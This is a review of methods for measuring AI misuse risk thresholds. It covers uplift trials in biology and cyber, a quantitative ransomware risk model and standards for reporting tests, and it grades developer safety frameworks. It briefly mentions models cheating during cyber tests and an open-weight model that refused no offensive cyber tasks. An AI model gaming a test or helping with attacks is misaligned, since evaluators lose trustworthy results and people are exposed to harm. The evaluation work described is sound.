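| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

The last column is the *uplift ratio*. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more, or a rise of at least 80 percentage points, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule the capability out.

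That caution was justified, because the ratio depends heavily on a control group of at most ten people. If the control average had been 12%, the bottom of its stated range, the same Opus 4 score would have given a ratio of 5.3, which is above both limits. If it had been 38%, the top of the range, the ratio would have been 1.7, which is below both.

Another flaw in this trial was that no model could have reached either version of the upper limit. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high, a rise of 75 points. The limit can be reached only on a task where people without the model score 20% or less.

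Even an accurate ratio can describe very different situations. A ratio of 2.5 could mean that the success rate rises from 1% to 2.5%, which is 15 more successes per thousand attempts, or from 40% to 100%, which is 600 more. On a very hard task, one or two lucky successes can produce a huge ratio, and if nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is undefined. A threshold stated as a ratio therefore also needs a stated baseline.

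Anthropic's scores were also grades for written plans, not estimates of the chance of success. Every participant made at least one mistake that the graders considered critical, so a plan that scored 63% could still have been certain to fail. Anthropic described text-based trials as much weaker proxies for real scenarios, which also involve practical skill, access to materials and persistence.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

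*Real uplift* means help with physical work rather than planning. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. Ten staff with no laboratory experience attempted a common research procedure, using either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1. The pilot was too small to produce a statistically significant result, but its organisers argued that observing how people use AI in the laboratory is valuable in itself.

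*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, held in the summer of 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five harmless tasks modelling the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and four hours of training in using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory work. One group could use the internet but not AI tools, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

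The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI either greatly lowering or greatly raising the completion rate. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

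Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, far more than actually did. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

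Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling is a sensible response to rare successes, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than an analysis fixed in advance. The estimate also describes single tasks rather than the whole sequence.

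The small effect was surprising because o3, one of the models available, had already outscored most experts on written virology questions. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not tell good advice from bad. People who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

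Some of the fault lay with the models. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They looked at a choice that participants made on a computer before starting one of the tasks by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had made workable choices in their final attempt. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

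They found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes behind those wrong choices. This makes the trial a poor guide to current models. If a lack of manual skill had caused all the failures, the result would have stayed relevant for longer, because new models affect people's manual skill only if they are better at teaching it.

### Computer-based trials in 2026

The measured effect is larger on tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers eight sets of biology tasks and two groups of novices. Ten people without a scientific background did written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, while 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

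The models often did better alone than the novices who were using them. An uplift trial measures the model's ability combined with the user's skill at using it, and here the user's skill was often the weaker of the two. This trial and the laboratory trial used different people, tasks and measures of success, so the difficulty of physical work may not fully explain the gap between 4.16 here and 1.42 in the laboratory.

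Anthropic tested specialists instead of novices for its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol, which graders checked for 18 possible critical failures. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 failures as notable. The Mythos group averaged 4.3 failures and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos group did significantly better than the internet group.

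The best protocol in each of the two AI groups had two critical failures, so the new model improved the average but not the best result. The average is informative for a threshold about how many people could do harm. If one success could be catastrophic, the best few participants matter more, and a group of 12 is too small to measure their performance well. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 failures over five runs, about the same as the specialists it helped.

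In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, reported on one of the largest trials so far, with 527 usable entries from non-experts. Participants wrote attack plans in one of four domains, using either an unreleased Amazon model or an ordinary search engine. One group worked without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second, so the researchers could measure how much the model helped people improve a plan separately from how much it helped them write one. Each plan's score was based on four to six expert gradings, and the graders did not know whether the participant had used the model.

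The trial had a decision rule that other teams could copy. The model counted as providing *material uplift* only if at least one measure improved by 10% or more of its scale and the improvement was statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures tested. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones.

| Domain | Expert-level ratings | Graders' estimate of successful delivery | Material uplift |
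|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The ratings describe the technical instruction in plans made with the model. All four domains exceeded the 10% mark that Gupta and colleagues had set for expert-level help, but only one showed material uplift. The result would therefore have depended on whether the threshold was based on the quality of a model's instructions or on what people gained. In at least one domain, the model significantly helped with one kind of plan, new or revised, and made the other significantly worse. A trial that tested only one kind would have missed this.

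After Amazon added protections and repeated the test, the model no longer met the rule. The delivery estimates are expert guesses about plans that nobody carried out, although they resemble the likelihoods that a risk threshold needs.

### Trials outside biology

Most evidence on AI cyber capabilities comes from tests of models working without a human partner. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 names help for unsophisticated attackers as a concern, but its tests have the model attempt hacking challenges alone. These results are still informative, because a model that can break into a network unaided requires little skill from its user, but they do not show whether an amateur could pick a target, direct the model and deal with defenders.

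For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials. One, who was working on a cyber trial with stand-in attackers, worried about whether the simulated systems resembled real ones: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

Trials with software developers have the same basic design. METR found in 2025 that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time. METR studied the kind of developers it wanted to understand, working on their own projects, so the trial avoided the problem of stand-in attackers. But the trial measured working time on ordinary programming. A threshold for AI research usually concerns full automation or faster progress across a whole company, and time saved on single tasks does not convert directly into either.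 The tools tested are also long out of date.

### How far a threshold can rely on trials

Small samples are a recurring problem. The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and as Active Site found, even 153 can be too few when success is rare. A rule that requires statistical significance favours the developer, because a small or noisy trial is more likely to end in a finding of "no uplift". Amazon's strict rule makes real effects easier to miss, because it corrects for many measures and requires two comparisons to agree. It would be safer to rule out a capability by comparing the upper end of the uncertainty interval with the threshold. The pooled estimate from the laboratory trial, for example, makes a tripling of success on a typical task look unlikely, but not a doubling.

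Researchers cannot recruit real attackers. The students and contractors who take part instead have different motives, and most stop when the session ends. Trials also define "novice" differently. Active Site accepted people with up to two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For its biological plans, Amazon required at least one relevant college-level course and excluded anyone who had completed a degree in the field. It had to set separate limits for each of the four domains. Publishing such limits at least lets a second team recruit similar people.

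Skill with AI varies too, and it changes over time. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected a person new to AI to gain little at first and perhaps much more after six months of practice. Researchers can make the comparison fairer by training participants beforehand or balancing experience across groups, but a trial of today's users can still underestimate what people will do with the same model next year.

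Using safe stand-in tasks limits what a trial can establish, whether participants succeed or fail. Active Site left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and split the work into separate tasks, so success in the trial would not have shown that a novice could complete a real project. Failure on one route does not rule out success on others. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed using shared collections of tasks and asking experts before a trial what each possible result would imply for real risk. Active Site's forecasts served a similar purpose by showing how far the outcome was from what specialists had expected.

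Choosing a fair comparison group is also getting harder. Search engines now include AI answers, and few people work entirely without AI. Anthropic measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2023, which keeps the baseline fixed but no longer reflects the options an attacker has. Ziosi and colleagues warned that using last year's models as the baseline would let small increases add up unnoticed. Results from trials with different baselines are not comparable unless each report states which one it used. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines as the basis for a common standard.

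Models also change while a trial is running. Active Site's participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the eight weeks, so the trial measured a changing set of models. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, though its name had stayed the same. Developers could solve this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version until the trial ends.

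The delay is harder to remove. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was under way. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Money was a smaller obstacle than the demand on staff. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), put its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another set of biology questions.

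The proposed solution is to run trials about twice a year and use them to validate cheaper question sets. Evaluators would give the question sets to the models the participants used and check whether the models with higher scores also gave participants greater uplift. Developers could then use the question sets to test each release between trials. With two trials a year, it would take several years to measure this relationship with any precision, and most question sets become too easy for new models much sooner than that. The proposal also depends on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release, which they cannot do once people have downloaded the model and can run it on their own computers.

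## Risk models, expert estimates and observed attacks

Uplift trials do not show how much harm would follow from the help they measure. Working that out requires estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a safety non-profit, published a method for making these estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general approach, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

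### Six steps from a score to an estimate of damage

1. **Choose the scenarios.** The team combines types of attacker, target and attack method. The cyber categories gave 560 combinations in one count. The team kept nine, favouring attacks that are already common, realistic and likely to change with AI. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's best hackers.
2. **Split each scenario into factors.** There are four: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The team splits the chance of success further, into steps that must all go right. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, but they can leave out routes that an expert's overall judgement would have covered.
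3. **Estimate a baseline without AI.** The figures come from police, security companies and past cases, and an outside expert reviews them. To test this review, the team gave one expert twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately falsified along with their justifications. The expert objected to all three.
4. **Choose indicators.** An indicator here is a benchmark score that serves as indirect evidence about a factor. Uplift trials would be more comprehensive, but they are expensive and soon out of date. The benchmark has to be relevant and respected, and it must not be saturated.
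5. **Ask experts what a score would mean.** Experts imagine an AI model that reliably solves a certain benchmark task and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. They estimate each factor for attackers who have that model, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. They then discuss their answers and estimate again. This is a form of *Delphi study*, a standard way of collecting expert judgement in rounds.
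6. **Simulate the total.** A computer draws a value for each factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many thousands of times with experts picked at random. The result is a spread of possible annual damage, which supports statements such as "there is an X% chance that damage exceeds $Y a year".

### A worked example: ransomware against smaller firms

One of the nine scenarios concerns criminal gangs of about ten people. They break into firms with 75 to 250 employees, steal data, lock the firm's files and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues publish the full baseline calculation:

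- **Gangs: 10.** The team started from about 200 gangs of this size. It assumed that 40% attack firms of this kind, that 40% of those both steal and lock data, and that 29% of those get in by the route in the scenario.
- **Attempts per gang per year: 200.** This is a compromise between three estimates. Staff time suggested 150, past successes suggested 350, and the income a gang needs suggested 400.
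- **Chance of success: 6.4%.** Nine steps can fail, and each has a most likely success rate of between 50% and 90%. Multiplying the nine rates gives 6.4%.
- **Damage per success: about $0.8 million.** Recovery costs about $650,000. Some 30% of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so this adds about $165,000 per attack.

The product is about $102 million a year. The team checked the ransom part by scaling it to all criminals in this business, which gave roughly $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in ransoms worldwide in 2024. The two figures are reasonably close, but the check assumes that every criminal earns about the same, and it does not cover recovery costs, which make up 80% of the total.

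Several inputs are little more than informed guesses. For example, the sources disagreed widely on what share of gangs both steal and lock data, and the team chose 40% because it was the most directly usable figure. Doubling that share would double the final answer. The estimate of 350 attempts assumed that 10% succeed, and using the 6.4% that the team later calculated would have raised it to about 550.

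The next table compares the baseline with estimates for gangs that use AI. The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The ranges for gangs that use AI come from AI estimators, which the team used alongside human experts.

| Factor | Without AI: most likely value (range) | With AI at the 2025 benchmark scores: range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 (1 to 40) | 4 to 58 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 71 to 588 |
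| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 0.4% to 15% |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65 million ($0.3 million to $1.5 million) | $0.28 million to $1.84 million |
| Total damage per year | About $102 million, by simple multiplication | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |

The top of the range for total damage is about 200 times the bottom. If a regulator set a limit of $500 million a year for this scenario, it could not tell from the estimate whether AI had pushed the damage over that limit. The baseline of $102 million also lies inside the range, but this does not show that AI makes no difference. Both columns depend on the same uncertain figures for how many gangs there are and how often they attack, so the change caused by AI could be less uncertain than the total.

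The simulation treats the benchmark score as exactly known, so the 200-fold range would remain even if the test were perfectly repeatable. Any variation between runs or scaffolds would widen the range. Better data on a single factor would not narrow it much, because all four factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty.

The true uncertainty is probably wider still. The range describes uncertainty about average annual damage, and experts find it hard to account for rare, enormous attacks when estimating an average. The risk model also leaves out improvements in defence and the possibility that a higher success rate would attract more gangs. Murray and colleagues advise against using their figures for decisions at this stage. They publish them so that other experts can identify exactly which numbers they think are wrong.

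### How benchmark scores enter the calculation

The team used two benchmarks of about 40 tasks each. Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team used BountyBench to inform estimates of the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the early steps of the attack, and Cybench for some later steps and the damage. Some of these links are weak. For example, the team tied ransom size to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but conceded that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark.

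The experts had estimated what it would mean for AI to solve particular tasks, so the team had to convert each percentage score into a "hardest task solved". For Cybench, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had reported as solving 55% of 37 tasks, or about 20 of the full 42 (48%). The team then assumed that the model could solve the easiest 48% of tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team had needed. The closest task the AI estimators had considered took people 43 minutes. The human experts had considered fewer tasks, and their closest match took 11 minutes, so their estimates for "current AI" described a weaker model.

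The best BountyBench result the team knew of came from OpenAI's o3 running in the company's coding tool. It solved five tasks, with three tries at each. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty with AI help, and the solved ones were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would take the sum past 113, so the team treated the system as able to solve the easiest 14 tasks and nothing harder. It had actually failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder ones. Counting solved tasks instead would have placed it at number 5, so two teams with identical test results could arrive at different risk estimates before consulting any expert.

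These scores are now well out of date. The BountyBench result was old even at the time, and the team expected it to understate what AI could do. Cybench is saturated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports that both Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on it in a single try.

The risk model includes a "saturated" case, in which AI can solve the hardest tasks the team selected from both benchmarks. For that case, the AI estimators put annual damage from the ransomware scenario at $30 million to $2.9 billion. AI reached this level on Cybench within about six months of the team's final simulations in October 2025, so the benchmark no longer qualifies as an indicator under the team's own rule. Further progress will not change the Cybench inputs, even if new models are much better at real attacks.

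Replacing it means asking the experts again. For the ransomware scenario, each expert had to make 50 estimates and give a range and a justification for each. One scenario can take people who know both AI and cybersecurity up to a month of part-time work.

### Human experts and AI estimators

The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team relied on estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it prompted to answer as five kinds of security specialist. It also ran these AI estimators on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts.

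The AI estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. The AI estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors magnified these differences, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the AI estimate.

Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. Both made mistakes that suggest caution:

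- The AI estimators sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable model. This contradicts their instructions, under which a model that solves a harder task can also solve all the easier ones.
- In two of the nine scenarios, they concluded that AI would reduce the damage. They argued that unreliable tools would get in skilled attackers' way. But they had also replaced lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more even ones, which lowers the average even if nothing else changes.
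- One human expert gave a figure of a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task linked to one factor.
- Experts whose answers were far from the group average should have been less sure of themselves. Some were, but for others there was almost no connection.

Other evidence also suggests that AI estimators tend to underestimate risk, at least by the standard of human judgement. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated security risks lower than human professionals did on 18 questions. The gap was widest with senior staff and specialists. If Murray and colleagues' estimators share this tendency, the results for the eight scenarios without human estimates are probably too low as well.

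The human experts often disagreed about criminals rather than AI. Some thought that technical skill was not the main barrier to entering the ransomware business, because newcomers need money and a reputation. Others expected AI to let newcomers work alone. The experts also disagreed on whether a model that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom. A capability test could help answer the question about negotiation, but not the one about how criminals organise themselves.

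A workshop on AI risk modelling did not settle who should make such estimates. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), some participants worried that nobody had shown AI estimators to be valid for this purpose. Others wanted to test them as a substitute for human experts, because suitable experts are scarce and expensive. It is also unclear whether "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, can judge how much a given ability helps with one step of a cyberattack. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) sensibly concentrates on how to evaluate AI panels before anyone uses them in risk models.

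*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyber experts can base their risk estimates on decades of records of breaches and software flaws, while biology has no comparable database of attacks, so experts there have to reason about events that have never happened. It recommends that the biology experts include people who know biological weapons and biodefence, as well as people who can interpret test scores.

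A larger panel would not remove this difficulty. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts in 37 countries, who estimated how severe the harm from AI would be over five years. Their estimates cover broad categories of risk, so they can help governments set priorities, but a developer can't use them to work out what a particular test score implies.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

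Any estimate of added risk depends on the baseline. Murray and colleagues compare attackers who use AI with attackers who have no useful AI. Many developers and officials prefer to consider marginal risk, the risk a new model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for the marginal approach, in which evaluators measure what a model adds to the tools an attacker already has. CSIS also finds this approach in NIST's guidance on misuse. The paper compares an attacker's skills, money and equipment to a partly built ladder. A model matters if it adds missing rungs, and the same model can add many for a novice and few for a state laboratory. The approach is useful in practice because withholding a model that does no more than a free one would prevent little harm and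 could deprive defenders of a useful tool.

Ziosi and colleagues raised the opposite concern, that the baseline moves. Suppose each new model adds 10% to the annual damage from cyberattacks, and every developer accepts any increase below 15%. After eight releases, annual damage would have more than doubled without any developer exceeding the limit.

In cyber, the baseline moves quickly because anyone can download and run open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that these models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months. For general abilities, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in 2026.

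A threshold for marginal risk has to specify the date and the models in the comparison, because a model's marginal risk falls as freely available models catch up. Suppose a company tests a model in April and finds that it can carry out attacks that no freely available model can, so its marginal risk is high. If freely available models are seven months behind, attackers can download an equally capable model by November. A second company that tests a similar model in December would get the same score but find almost no marginal risk.

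The free alternatives also come with fewer safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a SaferAI evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks. Murray and colleagues' risk model assumes that attackers can use all of an AI model's abilities, which is realistic for a model like GLM-5.2.

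Restricting the best closed models is still useful if it gains six months and defenders use the time to find and fix flaws. Some commentators conclude that such restrictions have become pointless. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes this view and interprets a warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as supporting it. The argument against restrictions is stronger for a closed model that only matches the free ones than for one well ahead of them.

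Marginal risk helps a company judge how releasing one more model would change the risk, while a fixed baseline helps a government judge whether total risk has become unacceptable, whoever caused it. Murray and colleagues' method could provide both comparisons, since its indicators can be set first to the best open-weight model's score and then to the new model's. Publishing only the marginal figure would hide the rise in total risk.

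### Comparing the estimates with real attacks

Reports of real attacks provide a check that does not depend on expert opinion. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or using illicitly resold access to AI models. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. It said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

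The timing broadly fits the test results. Open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months, so the best open-weight models in September were about as capable as the best closed models of February or March. Claude Opus 4.6, which solved every task on Cybench, was released around then. Attackers may therefore have had access to AI close to the "saturated" level on that benchmark. The risk model predicts more damage from AI at that level than from the AI of 2025.

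This is weak support for the risk model, however. The model predicted an increase in seven of its nine scenarios at 2025 scores, but almost anyone following the field would have expected attacks to rise. A stricter test would check each factor in the model separately. For example, the AI estimators thought that fear of detection and a lack of infrastructure would limit how often each gang attacks, and the number of attempts was not the main cause of change in any scenario. "More persistent" attacks could be evidence against that, but the centre's description does not distinguish between existing gangs attacking more often and new gangs starting to attack.

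It is also hard to tell how much of the rise AI caused. Victims often do not report attacks, and many failed attempts go unnoticed. Investigators may have become better at recognising AI use, which would raise the count even if attackers had changed nothing. Model prices may matter as much as capability, since attackers who could not afford a capable model in spring may have found a cheaper one by autumn. The centre reported attacks, while the risk model estimates financial damage. If most of the extra attacks fail, the number of attacks can rise sharply with little effect on losses.

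Murray and colleagues explain how evidence could count against a risk model. If the model predicts ten times as much damage as the no-AI baseline, and consistent yearly figures show no change, the team should revise its estimates. A smaller effect, such as 30%, would be hard to detect because ransomware losses vary greatly even without AI. In the survey figures the team used for its baseline, the average cost of recovering from an attack rose by about half between 2023 and 2024, then fell by nearly half in 2025.

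Predicting attacks from test scores also requires predicting the scores. The Decoder reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" the trend AISI had estimated for cyber tasks in February 2026, a doubling time of 4.7 months. A forecast of harm based on that trend would have been too low even if forecasters had perfectly understood how scores relate to harm.

A fair test would need predictions published in advance for specific kinds of attack, followed by consistent annual counts of attackers, attempts and successes. It would also need records of which AI models the attackers used. Security agencies and insurers could collect some of this data for cybercrime, where attacks are frequent. In biology, the absence of recent attacks puts an upper limit on past risk, but it cannot show whether a new model has doubled a very small probability of an attack.

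## What developers' published frameworks and test reports specify

Outsiders can judge whether a model has crossed a threshold only from what its developer publishes, mainly a safety framework and a report for each model with its test results. To check the results against the framework, outsiders need to know which result would have crossed the threshold and how the developer got the result it reports.

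### A checklist for biology and chemistry tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. They developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the model report should contain |
|---|---|---|
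| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and type of attacker the test concerns, the scores that would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, where the answer key came from, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts, tools and computing limits |
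| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores and how the testers obtained them, or a reason for having none and another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

A report earns half a point for giving the minimum information on a criterion, and a full point if it gives all or most of the further details. McCaslin and colleagues think a report allows independent scrutiny only if it earns full points on every criterion. Information in other documents does not count, so if a benchmark's makers published an expert baseline and the developer leaves it out of the model report, the report loses the points for it.

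The criterion on ruling a capability in or out is the closest to a threshold. For full credit, the developer must state which scores would settle the question, justify them, and disclose whether it chose them before or after running the test. In the paper's hypothetical example, science undergraduates average 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert-level skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and leads to further tests. Reporting only a 60% threshold would hide this difference in the strength of the evidence.

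The criteria on elicitation and model version show whether the score describes the product people will use. A developer that tested an earlier version has to estimate how much more capable the released one is. The developer also has to list the safeguards that were on and say how hard the testers tried to get round them. In another invented example, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions but reaches 63.7% with a better scaffold, more computing power and the best of five answers. If the limit were 60%, the model would stay below it in the first set-up and exceed it in the second.

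The developer has to report a confidence interval or similar measure of uncertainty for a score, and the number of runs. If it uses a human baseline, it has to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, how long they had and what they could look up. A developer without a human baseline can compare its model with a stronger one. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this can have a ratchet effect, the same moving-baseline problem that arises with marginal risk.

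The falsification criterion covers the overall conclusion rather than a single test. The developer must describe what evidence would have led to a higher risk level and disclose whether it registered those conditions in advance, publicly or with a credible outside body. One sample entry lists five conditions, of which three would have been enough. They include beating the experts' average on at least two benchmarks and raising novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

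STREAM grades only the reporting of a test. A developer could earn every point by fully describing a badly designed test, so a high grade is no evidence that a model is safe. The full description would, though, let readers spot the bad design. The first version applies to benchmarks and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cyber and AI research. Cyber tests would need some new criteria, such as how the developer scored runs in which the model cheated.

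### Three model reports from 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped to write the checklist. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. The companies had published them between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. For most tests, two analysts graded the report separately, and the third helped them settle their differences. The companies could comment on the grades.

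Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and for AI graders, which left 23 to compare. Of these, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of the 16 were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven. Results for single tests were lower. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one laboratory-protocol test and 8 of the 22 that applied to a set of long biology questions. In Anthropic's report, the best result for any test was 11 of 23, and in Google DeepMind's it was 5 of 19.

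The seven missing items included full details of elicitation and the conditions that would have falsified the conclusion. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak prompting, or how much higher the score would have had to be to change the conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not explain how it would combine the results into a verdict. OpenAI set "indicative thresholds" for internal use.

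No report contained a sample question. Anthropic's report covered a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the questions tested factual knowledge or planning. They suggest publishing one question with the sensitive parts blacked out, as OpenAI did in an earlier study.

All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but reported it differently. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals without human scores, and the other two did the reverse. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's six test results, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the others. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's performance relative to the experts, because they had taken a harder version of the virology test.

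The choice of test version also hid o3's improvement over its predecessor, o1, from readers of OpenAI's model report. OpenAI used a version in which each question has a single correct answer, and both models scored 59%. The test's makers later ran both models on the all-or-nothing version they recommend, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and the makers had not yet published their recommendation.

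Three reports are a small sample, and the models in them are now several generations old. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a more recent and broader comparison of companies. It ranks Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing OpenAI's wider range of evaluations and varied use of outside testers. A company's grade does not show whether a given model report states which result would have changed its conclusion.

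### Thresholds in twelve safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, each on a scale from 0% to 100%. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

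The scores were particularly low on the criteria that concern thresholds:

| What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds described in words | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did best, with 50% each |
| Numerical capability thresholds | Eight of twelve companies scored 10% or less |
| Numerical thresholds for safeguards | No company scored above 10% |
| Acceptable risk stated as probability and severity | No company scored above 10% |
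| Reasons to think that the thresholds keep risk acceptable | Google DeepMind did best, with 50% |

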